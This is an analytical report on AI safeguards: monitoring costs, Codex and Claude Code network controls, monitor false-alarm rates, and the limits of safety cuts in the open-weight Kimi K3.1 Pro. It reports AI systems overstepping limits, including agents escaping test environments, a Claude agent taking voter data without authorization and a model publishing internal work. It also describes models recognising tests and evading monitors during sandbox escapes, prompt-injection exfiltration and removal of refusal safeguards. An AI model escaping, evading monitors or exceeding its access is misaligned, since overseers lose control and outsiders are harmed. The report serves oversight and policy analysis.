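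Public release exposes the model to people who want to misuse it. Classifiers block dangerous requests, and OpenAI's human and AI investigators look afterwards for customers involved in hacking or biological misuse and for misbehaviour by the models. An investigator can connect evidence from several accounts, which a classifier judging a single request cannot do. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for people it has vetted, through the programmes Daybreak, for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, for life scientists. Both programmes are examples of what Shevlane calls structured access.

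### What the controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between kinds of training and evaluation. The delays may have been a greater burden. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Because of the September incident, it paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not yet meet its safety standards.

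Much of this cost was a one-off, since OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems while trying to use them. The computing for monitoring is an ongoing cost that grows with use. The 20% estimate comes from research, so the figure may be different for the same monitoring across all of OpenAI's customers. If it held there, it would be a noticeable but bearable addition to the price. A small company that hosts open-weight models on thin margins might find it harder to absorb, especially if its competitors didn't monitor.

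### One set of rules or several

OpenAI uses the same four kinds of protection (alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring) at every stage, in different proportions, and reviews alerts from employees' use before it releases a model to the public. It presents these controls as one system, but its rules on internet access differ in kind between research and employee use. In research, a connection to the live internet is an emergency that stops the work. For an employee's agent, the same connection is normal, so the monitor has to evaluate what the agent does with it.

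The July break-in is the best argument for a single set of rules. OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented it, but had assigned them to other uses of the same technology. If every safeguard had been on by default, someone would have had to ask to remove each one and give a reason. There was a good reason to remove the classifiers, but probably none to remove the monitors. Common rules would also let test results apply to customers' use, as Singh and colleagues' weakest-link rule requires. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's experiment suggests how much the controls can matter.

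There are also good reasons for separate rules. An agent can't use a stored copy of the web to compare today's flight prices for a customer. Classifiers that protect the public would make a hacking test pointless, and they also get in the way of legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the break-in. OpenAI can read everything its research models do without invading anyone's privacy, but a customer's agent may be handling medical records or unpublished code. Rules strict enough for an unfinished model would make the finished one much less useful and give customers a reason to switch to a provider with weaker rules.

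These arguments mostly concern different controls, so OpenAI doesn't have to choose one design for everything. Blocking and isolation have to vary with the purpose because they change what a model can do. Keeping records, watching for attacks and being able to stop a model quickly don't change what it can do, so there is little reason to drop them at any stage. Privacy is a reason to limit who reads a customer's records and how long the provider keeps them, but not a reason to keep no records. On this view, OpenAI was right to extend monitoring across research and internal use. It should keep requiring the stored web for training and for any tests that don't need live access.

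OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them. California wants a court to limit that freedom by ordering safeguards. The state sued the company in November over what its attorney general says were at least 80 incidents of agents escaping from testing environments.

OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to have automatic review on, but only recommends it to customers. Customers also choose how much of the internet Codex can reach. Leaving these choices to customers makes sense if a mistake would damage only their own files. It is harder to defend when an agent has live internet access, because the people it might harm, like those at Hugging Face, have no say in the settings.

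## Internet controls in deployed agents: the example of Codex

Codex has a cloud version, which runs on OpenAI's computers, and a local version, which runs on the user's. The cloud version is closer to a test environment because OpenAI owns the network the agent uses. Even in the cloud version, the customer decides how much of the internet the agent can reach.

### A cloud task, step by step

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks Codex to fix a bug in the checkout page. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, OpenAI first creates a container, which is an isolated workspace, and copies the shop's code into it. A setup script then installs the other software the shop depends on. The script has full internet access to download that software, and it can use secrets, such as the password for a private package registry.

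In the agent phase, which comes next, OpenAI removes the secrets from the container and keeps the internet connection off unless the customer has turned it on. The agent writes code, runs commands and checks its own work in a loop. It then presents an answer and a list of its changes, and the customer decides whether to submit the changes to the project.

The connection goes off at that point because an agent is less predictable than a setup script, whose commands the customer chose beforehand. An agent chooses its commands as it works, and what it reads can influence the choice. OpenAI warns customers about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In its example, a bug report contains a command that sends details of the customer's latest code change to an attacker. An offline agent can't send them. Withholding secrets from the agent also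 limits what it can leak, but environment variables, which hold a program's settings, stay available throughout the task, so the agent can still read a password that a customer keeps there.

Customers can turn on internet access for the agent in one project environment at a time and choose an allowlist. They can fill in an empty list, use the ready-made list for downloading packages, or allow every site. The ready-made list has 71 entries, including GitHub, which Kimi could also access when it obtained the answers to Frontier Security's test. The list saves customers from maintaining their own, but far fewer sites could be enough for a narrow task.

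Customers can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which mainly retrieve information, and block types such as POST and DELETE, which send or change it. The agent could then read a bug report but not post a reply. This makes leaks harder but does not rule them out, because a request to read a page can carry data in its address.

Even when a customer allows full internet access, all outbound traffic from a cloud task passes through a proxy, a relay server that OpenAI runs for security and to prevent abuse. OpenAI could therefore see which sites the agent contacts and stop a dangerous session. Its documentation doesn't specify what the proxy records or when OpenAI steps in, so customers can't tell how closely their traffic is monitored.

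The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to have changed these settings. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a Chinese edition of the guide from September 2026, lists the same default and options as the English edition from May. Leaving the settings unchanged is defensible, since the models in the July test ran without Codex's safeguards.

### Different companies, different defaults

The cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs behind its developer's proxy, but it starts with internet access. New environments are set to Limited, the middle of three access levels (None, Limited and Full), which lets the agent reach package registries and many other development sites. The allowed sites include every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent space, so the agent could still read material from untrusted publishers.

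Some traffic bypasses Claude Code's allowlist. At every access level, the agent can reach GitHub, any outside service the customer has connected, and most sites for which the customer has stored a key. Anthropic routes GitHub requests through a separate proxy, which serves requests only for the repositories (code projects) the customer has attached to the session and blocks branch deletion. The proxy is more precise than an allowlist, which must permit or block a whole site. However, public files on GitHub remain readable through another address on the default list, so the proxy is better at preventing unwanted changes than unwanted reading.

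The two companies also handle secrets, such as passwords and keys, differently. Codex removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't use a service that needs one. Anthropic's proxy can add the key to a request after it has left the agent's machine, which lets the agent use the service without seeing the key.

Other companies have chosen different defaults. GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, while Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, gives its cloud agent internet access by default and lets customers restrict it. A customer's choice of product therefore determines whether the agent starts offline, with an allowlist, or with open access.

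Codex's default protects outsiders best if customers leave it on, but a programmer whose agent can't install a package may lose patience and open access to everything. A moderate default like Claude Code's might leave fewer people with unrestricted agents. Figures on how many customers choose full access would help show which default works best in practice.

### Who sees, blocks and switches off

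The provider of a hosted model always receives the conversation, including the commands the model writes and any results returned to it. The agent's internet traffic passes through the provider's computers only if the agent's tools run there.

In a provider's own app, the provider usually handles both. In January 2026, the software developer Simon Willison experimented with the workspace in which ChatGPT runs code. He reports in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) that ordinary code could not make outbound connections, but package installers could download software through OpenAI's internal relays, and a separate tool could fetch selected public addresses. OpenAI built these limits into the app, so it can tighten or lift them for all users.

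An API customer running its own tools has much more control. When the model calls a tool to fetch a web page, the customer's software fetches the page and returns the text. The customer can block the connection or remove its own block. The provider sees the tool call and the returned text, and it can refuse to continue or close the account. But it can't see connections that the customer's program makes without reporting them. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for Claude Code, in which sessions run on the customer's computers and internet traffic leaves through the customer's network instead of Anthropic's proxy.

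Some businesses allow the provider to retain their content only briefly or not at all. A classifier can still check the text as it passes, but the provider's staff can't review it later. Discovering a break-in late, as Anthropic did with the one in January, would then depend on the customer's own records.

A business that uses Codex can export logs of prompts, approvals, results and the connections that Codex's network controls allowed or refused. Its administrators can also set rules that employees cannot override. OpenAI (2026), in an account of how its own staff used Codex in May, described a policy that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI said it does not run Codex with open-ended outbound access, an option it offers to customers, even though it had a security team and an AI system to sort through the alerts.

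An agent on a user's own machine is the hardest of these cases for a provider to control. The local version of Codex starts with the network off and asks before using it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that users can remove both the sandbox and the approval requests, a setting that OpenAI labels dangerous. The agent's traffic then goes straight from the user's computer to the internet. OpenAI still receives the conversation, but automatic review no longer helps, because the reviewer checks only actions that need approval. The same setting also switches web search from OpenAI's stored index of results, which is the default, to live pages.

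| Setting | Who sees the internet traffic | Who can block it | Who can turn the control off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| API customer with its own tools | The customer; the provider sees what goes to and from the model | The customer; the provider can stop serving the model | The customer, for the network; the provider, for its classifiers |
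| Business with restricted retention | Whoever runs the tools; the provider keeps little or no record | The business's administrators, and the provider while the agent runs | Administrators, for the business's rules |
| Agent on a user's own machine | The user, or an employer that monitors the machine | The user or employer | The user, unless an employer has locked the settings |

A self-hosted model goes one step further, since no provider receives even the conversation.

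Safeguards on the text can also differ between these settings, even when the model is the same. In November 2026 NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots' answers about voting. About a third of Claude's answers on practical matters were wrong or out of date. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test got comparable results through the ordinary website, so the missing safeguards may not explain the errors. But Anthropic's response confirms that a customer can reach Claude by a route with fewer protections.

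This difference dates back to at least 2024, when Anthropic planned to bring its election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the API later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The approach is reasonable in that a developer building a spelling checker does not need a notice about polling stations. But because of the difference, a test of either the app or the API cannot establish how the other behaves.

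### Why tests are not enough

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that can work alone for hours or days. Staff use of the model revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, which is good evidence for monitoring after testing ends. In one case, the model published work that was meant to stay inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but other people had already seen it and went on to use it.

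OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay doesn't show how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failures, because the set was small and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. The discovery of the original failures is stronger evidence that monitoring is useful, since without monitoring of staff sessions, OpenAI might have released the model with the same problems.

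Models' growing ability to recognise tests is another reason to keep monitoring them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI published the finding on December 2 with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarised the results. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests might behave well in the tests and differently once released.

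The 96% figure does not show that this happened, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. A blogger who writes as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a real choice the model made. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

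A model could behave better or worse in deployment than in testing. In AISI's cyber range, Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse because it treated real people as part of an exercise, and a model like that might be safer with customers. Another model might behave well only while it suspects a test. If a model suspects nearly every test, more tests of the same kind can't show which case applies, but records of ordinary use would at least show what the model does there.

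Records also help when people disagree about how serious an incident was. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, October 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had obtained the voter data on its own. In *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), Georgia officials stressed that the data was publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system. Both accounts can be true, and a log of the model's requests is the best way to establish exactly what it took.

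But monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is the need to reason in writing. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less if the model has less need to write it down.

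AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. These results are a reason to combine a monitor with network blocks.

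### Privacy, cost and power

The most serious objection to monitoring every deployment is that it would expose people's private lives. An agent may read someone's email, medical results and bank statements. Even a chatbot's records are revealing. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. It calculated that politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. Anthropic published only totals, but a company that can count these conversations could also find out who had them.

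A provider can limit the intrusion by recording less. A list of the sites an agent contacted, with the times and any blocked requests, reveals much less than the full text of its sessions. Software can check the records so that people read only the sessions it flags, and the provider can delete the rest after a fixed period. Even a site's address can still reveal something private, such as a visit to an addiction clinic's website. But these limits bring the monitoring closer to that on an ordinary company network, where employers often keep similar logs.

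Businesses such as law firms and hospitals have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential, and every extra copy increases the risk that a thief will steal it or a court will demand it. Codex lets these customers keep the logs in their own systems, but a customer who deliberately misuses an agent can then destroy the evidence. Customer-held logs therefore suit a hospital using a model with all its safeguards on better than a security firm with special access to a model's hacking abilities. It is reasonable to give the security firm that access only if there is a record it can't delete.

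Monitoring takes the most computing if a powerful model has to read everything. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computing came from its research systems. Automatic review in Codex also uses additional model calls, which can count towards the customer's usage. But a provider can start with a check that needs little computing and reserve the powerful model for what that check flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. From about 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those.

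Customers who can afford the reviewer may still be unwilling to wait for it. An agent that stops for a check before every command would be tedious to use. Logging causes almost no delay, but it can't stop an action. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model cautious, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Codex's reviewer avoids much of the delay because it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. This is a sensible compromise for protecting outsiders, since a mistake inside the sandbox mostly harms the customer.

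The objection about power is harder to answer. If every agent had to send its records to the company that made the model, a few companies would know what millions of people and businesses were doing, and could stop any of it. They might use this information to compete with their customers, or a government might demand it. Shevlane answered a similar worry by suggesting that public bodies could set the rules. Laws could limit who reads the records, let independent auditors check compliance, and let people appeal when a provider cuts them off. But these protections depend on a government that respects them. Customers who distrust one provider can switch to another, but that helps little if the law requires every provider to monitor.

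A duty to keep records is easier to defend than a duty to send them all to the model's developer. If an agent can act on the live internet, the provider, the customer or an independent company should be able to find out afterwards what it did. The case for a record is weaker when the agent works offline on the user's own files, because it can hardly harm anyone else. Customers who choose unrestricted access should also have to give a reason if they are using a model capable of serious attacks.

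### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor raises many false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider's customers run 10 million sessions, and the agent does something harmful in 1 in 10,000 of them. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Illustrative example | Sessions | Alerts |
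|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,989 |

The monitor raises about 11,000 alerts, of which about 9% are real, and misses ten harmful sessions. For every customer whose agent did something harmful, about ten others are wrongly suspected. If a person needed ten minutes to check each alert, the work would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year for one full-time employee. That is affordable if the 10 million sessions take place over a year, but if they take place in a single day, the company needs about 230 reviewers.

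The result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The rate in the example matches the upper limit that Irregular gave for its test incidents, and the rate among customers may be very different. Anthropic's election analysis found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or 1 in 50,000. At that rate, the same monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alarms but find only 198 real cases. About 2% of its alerts would be real.

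To make its alerts more trustworthy, the monitor has to flag fewer harmless sessions. Catching more of the harmful ones would hardly help, because it already catches nearly all of them. If the false alarm rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, about half the alerts in the original example would be real. Reducing the rate may take several attempts. AISI repeatedly revised a monitor for cheating in its tests to reduce false positives, and warned that the monitor might still miss some cases.

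A second check can also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another monitor reviews the 10,989 alerts and keeps 99% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. About 1,480 alerts would remain, and two-thirds of them would be real. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, they may misclassify the same harmless sessions, and the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

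With numbers like these, a provider should not close an account or report a customer because of a single automatic alert. A first response that is easy to reverse would be better. For example, the monitor for OpenAI's long-running model pauses the session and lets the user continue if the alarm was false. That works well when the agent has made a mistake and the user wants to stop it, but if the user is attempting the harm, someone else has to decide whether the session continues.

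## What happens to safeguards when weights are released: removal tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When a hosted agent sets off an alarm, the provider can pause the session, read the records and close the account. Nobody can do this to a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded, so developers that publish weights need another way to limit harm. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit it by cutting material about cyberattacks from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before release.

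### Why monitoring does not come with the download

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, explains how to run the model with common serving software. In one example, the user starts a server and queries it on their own machine, so Moonshot receives neither the conversation nor the model's internet traffic. Moonshot could build a monitor into one serving program, but the user could choose another. Moonshot recommended three serving programs for the previous model, Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

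Developers can still publish safeguards alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable but trivial for users to disable. It also points out that a developer can't take an open-weight model back. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

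The size of Kimi K3.1 Pro limits who can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Many users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor them if it chooses to. But a company or government with enough hardware can run the model privately, and smaller open-weight models need much less hardware.

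A licence can set terms that the software can't enforce. K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could use that agreement to require monitoring. Companies that run K3 only internally are exempt, and Moonshot would struggle to detect a breach by them even if they weren't. That leaves the controls to whoever runs the model. TechInformed cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations to decide who will monitor an agent, and who can stop it, before they connect it to real data.

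### How well refusals hold up

The download does include one safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, published by mid-June 2026, this safeguard was removed from models made by Meta and Google in under ten minutes. Because it can be removed so quickly, it will not deter anyone who has decided to misuse a model. But the removal time doesn't show how dangerous the altered model is, since a model that no longer refuses to help with an attack may still lack the knowledge to be useful.

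Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately. They studied ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. To measure willingness, they put together 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another model judge whether each answer complied. To measure knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They then multiplied the two results:

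effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × share of knowledge questions it answers correctly

The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. Suppose a model answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly. If it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, its score is about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05). If it has the same knowledge but complies with 95%, its score is about 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95).

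The results for Llama 3 on biology looked much like this example. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Their knowledge hardly changed, ranging from about 55% correct for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so the gap grew with model size. One removal technique lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another had little effect.

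The most useful finding for developers is that most of the original models, with their safeguards on, scored about the same regardless of size. A company that tested only the finished product would therefore have seen no sign that danger increased with size.

The score is rough. If each knowledge question has four options, a model that guesses gets about a quarter right, which makes small models look more dangerous than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also do worse on real dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. The study is also partly out of date, because it tested how models answer questions, and the agents of 2026 can carry out attacks.

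Its main lesson, that refusals hide an ability without reducing it, still matters for newer models. In a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive tasks, and quotes a warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Because nobody needed to remove the safeguards for such tasks, the main limit on misuse was the model's skill. It is therefore reasonable for a developer to try to reduce that skill.

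### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining on a huge body of text. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, an intermediate stage, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considers Moonshot's account of these cuts unusually frank for a product launch.

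Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections on. The model had three attempts to produce a working attack on each flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models, shown in the first column of figures below. The last column shows the calculated number of tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

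| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 without the cuts, so they prevented only about a sixth of the increase. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is right that Moonshot reduced the model's ability compared with what it might have been, but anyone who replaces K3 with the new model still gets one that is much better at hacking.

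Even the 9.5 points may be partly due to chance. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21 such as 42. If there were only 21, the whole effect of the cuts would be a difference of two tasks, which could easily arise by chance. The increase from K3 would be ten tasks, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Small tests are a common problem in this field. NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

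An attacker can also make more than three attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need five attempts to beat the score that the uncut version reached in three. The released model may never solve some tasks, however many attempts it gets. For the rest, an attacker may need little more than extra computing to make up for the cuts.

The most likely reason so much hacking ability survived is that hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can follow a large program and work out why it fails has many of the skills needed to attack it. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills and seems to have succeeded, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little generous, because the original training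 mix contained security tasks, but the score of 81% suggests that most of the ability did not come from those tasks.

K3's weakness at hacking may have had a similar cause. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that, if so, the training data would have contained few advanced attacks because Anthropic's classifiers block them. That would be accidental data filtering. If this explanation is right, the filtering did not hold K3's successor back for long.

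Moonshot doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it defends the release by placing K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The defence is partly convincing, because people could already download a DeepSeek model that scored higher on Moonshot's test. But the comparison with closed models leaves out their providers' safeguards, which a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro lacks.

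Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so outside researchers can now examine the released model. They can't repeat the comparison without the uncut version, but they could find out how much of the lost skill a determined user can restore through fine-tuning. This matters more for misuse than the model's performance at release.

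Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the cuts, which is rare and which other developers could copy. However, the cuts did little to replace monitoring. They slightly reduced the damage a user could do, but did not help anyone notice or stop it.

### Filtering, tamper resistance, staged release and audits

Other substitutes may work better. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave their best guesses about the main ones.

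| Substitute | AISI's judgement | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | One of the two most important techniques | Stays in the weights, but users can teach the model what it missed |
| Training that resists tampering | Users can easily undo current methods within minutes | Lasts until someone removes it |
| Filters and monitors released with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse | Works only while the user leaves it on |
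| Staged release | Lets the developer watch how people use the model before full release | Ends when the weights are public |
| Full-access audit | One of the two most important techniques | Already finished; it informs the decision to release |

AISI rates filtering highly because of research it did with the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They found that removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Filtering is more effective because a model that never saw the material has to learn it from scratch, while a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge.

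However, this result doesn't transfer easily to hacking. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked best on whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and even there the details matter, since one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can work where a dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one, such as offensive and defensive cybersecurity. Moonshot's experiment provides early, discouraging evidence on that question.

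The evidence from K3.1 Pro is not decisive, because Moonshot filtered the training data late. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and K3.1 Pro inherited K3's. A developer who filtered from the start might achieve more, but would risk making the model worse at programming and might not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run. Filtering also removes useful material. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents.

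Tamper resistance aims to make a model's safeguards hard to remove while leaving its useful abilities alone, but so far it has not made them hard to remove. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. If it took enough work, that would stop casual misuse, but only one person has to do the work, because that person can share the altered copy. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

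Staged release is more promising because it keeps monitoring in place for a while. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. For up to twelve days, it could see how customers used the model and could still have changed its mind. That is a short time compared with the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find the January break-in. Moonshot had also announced the deadline in advance, so missing it would have been awkward. A developer that took staging seriously would publish the weights only after meeting set conditions, such as a certain amount of monitored use without a serious incident, rather than by a set date.

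The hosted stage is also a good time for a full-access audit, in which outside experts receive the weights and try to draw out the model's most dangerous capabilities, including by fine-tuning it. They therefore test the model as a malicious user could modify it, which Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest developers should do. An audit of K3.1 Pro could have compared the cut and uncut versions on a larger test and checked how quickly fine-tuning closed the gap.

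But an audit reduces risk only if someone acts on a bad result. The most reliable action, which is last on AISI's list, is not to release a high-risk model's weights. Developers can also stop offering downloads later, which slows the model's spread, but existing copies remain in use.

### Hardware that keeps the model and the monitor together

All these substitutes are designed for a model that no longer has its monitor after release. Another approach uses hardware to keep the monitor attached. Some chips can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running there, and outsiders can check the signature.

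*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype built on this basis for AI agents. KNOX uses the user's request to list the actions the agent will need and the regulations that apply. Before each action, a monitor checks it against this list and blocks it if it doesn't match. KNOX then records the action and the decision in a log that several regulators can verify independently. In the researchers' tests, producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running cost.

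This is close to monitored internet access on a machine that the model's developer doesn't control, and the agents in the prototype use ordinary open-weight models. The main limitation is that the owner can also run the same open weights on another machine with no monitor, and the signed log only proves what the agent did inside the protected environment. KNOX therefore suits organisations that want to show they follow the rules, such as a bank using an agent on customers' accounts, but it doesn't stop people who want to avoid the rules.

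To cover them, a developer would have to publish only encrypted weights and give the key only to chips running an approved monitor. Users could still keep their data on their own hardware, one of the main attractions of self-hosting, but they could not freely alter the model, study its internal workings or run it with other software. The result would be more like a hosted model running in the customer's building. As with the locks that Shevlane described, it would no longer be an open-weight model. The developer might permit some fine-tuning inside the protected environment but would decide which changes to allow.

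The lock would also have to withstand attacks by the machine's owner. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, which is a fair assumption for a rented server in a guarded data centre but not for a computer at home. If one owner extracted the unencrypted weights and shared them, anyone could download a copy without the lock. If a model is dangerous enough to need the lock, it would be unwise to rely on the hardware alone and sell the locked version to the general public. Companies that rent out models, or businesses with audited premises, are better candidates to receive it.

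### The same safeguard or the same level of risk

A government could require the same safeguard for hosted and open-weight models, or require both to reach the same level of risk. The two requirements would have very different effects.

Suppose a rule requires every agent with strong hacking abilities to use a monitored internet connection. The provider of a hosted agent can comply by running a proxy, as OpenAI does for Codex in the cloud. A developer that publishes weights can comply by including a monitor in the download, but this changes little because the user can delete it. If the rule instead holds the developer responsible for keeping the monitor on, the developer can't comply, and the rule becomes a ban on releasing such weights. A government that wants this ban should argue for it openly.

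A duty to reach the same level of risk leaves the method to the developer, who could filter the data, withhold the strongest version or wait until defenders have caught up. The standard might still be very demanding. Suppose a hosted model can carry out 95% of the attacks in a test, but its classifiers and account checks stop 95% of attempts, so about 5% succeed. To match that level of risk, an open-weight model with no reliable safeguards could be capable of no more than about 5% of the attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 81%, would far exceed that limit, and even K3 would exceed it. The real figures for hosted models are uncertain, and attackers who get past a classifier once may do so again, but a fair comparison has to count the hosted model's safeguards as well as its capabilities.

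Moonshot's standard is much easier to meet because it requires only that closed models be more capable, so the permitted level of hacking ability rises every time a closed model improves. Developers can also point to each other's releases to justify their own. If DeepSeek's model is already available, a slightly weaker one from Moonshot seems to add little danger, and the next company can say the same about Moonshot's. Each release may be defensible on its own while their combined danger keeps growing. A fixed limit, based on what an altered model can do, would avoid this, though regulators would have to revise it as defences improved.

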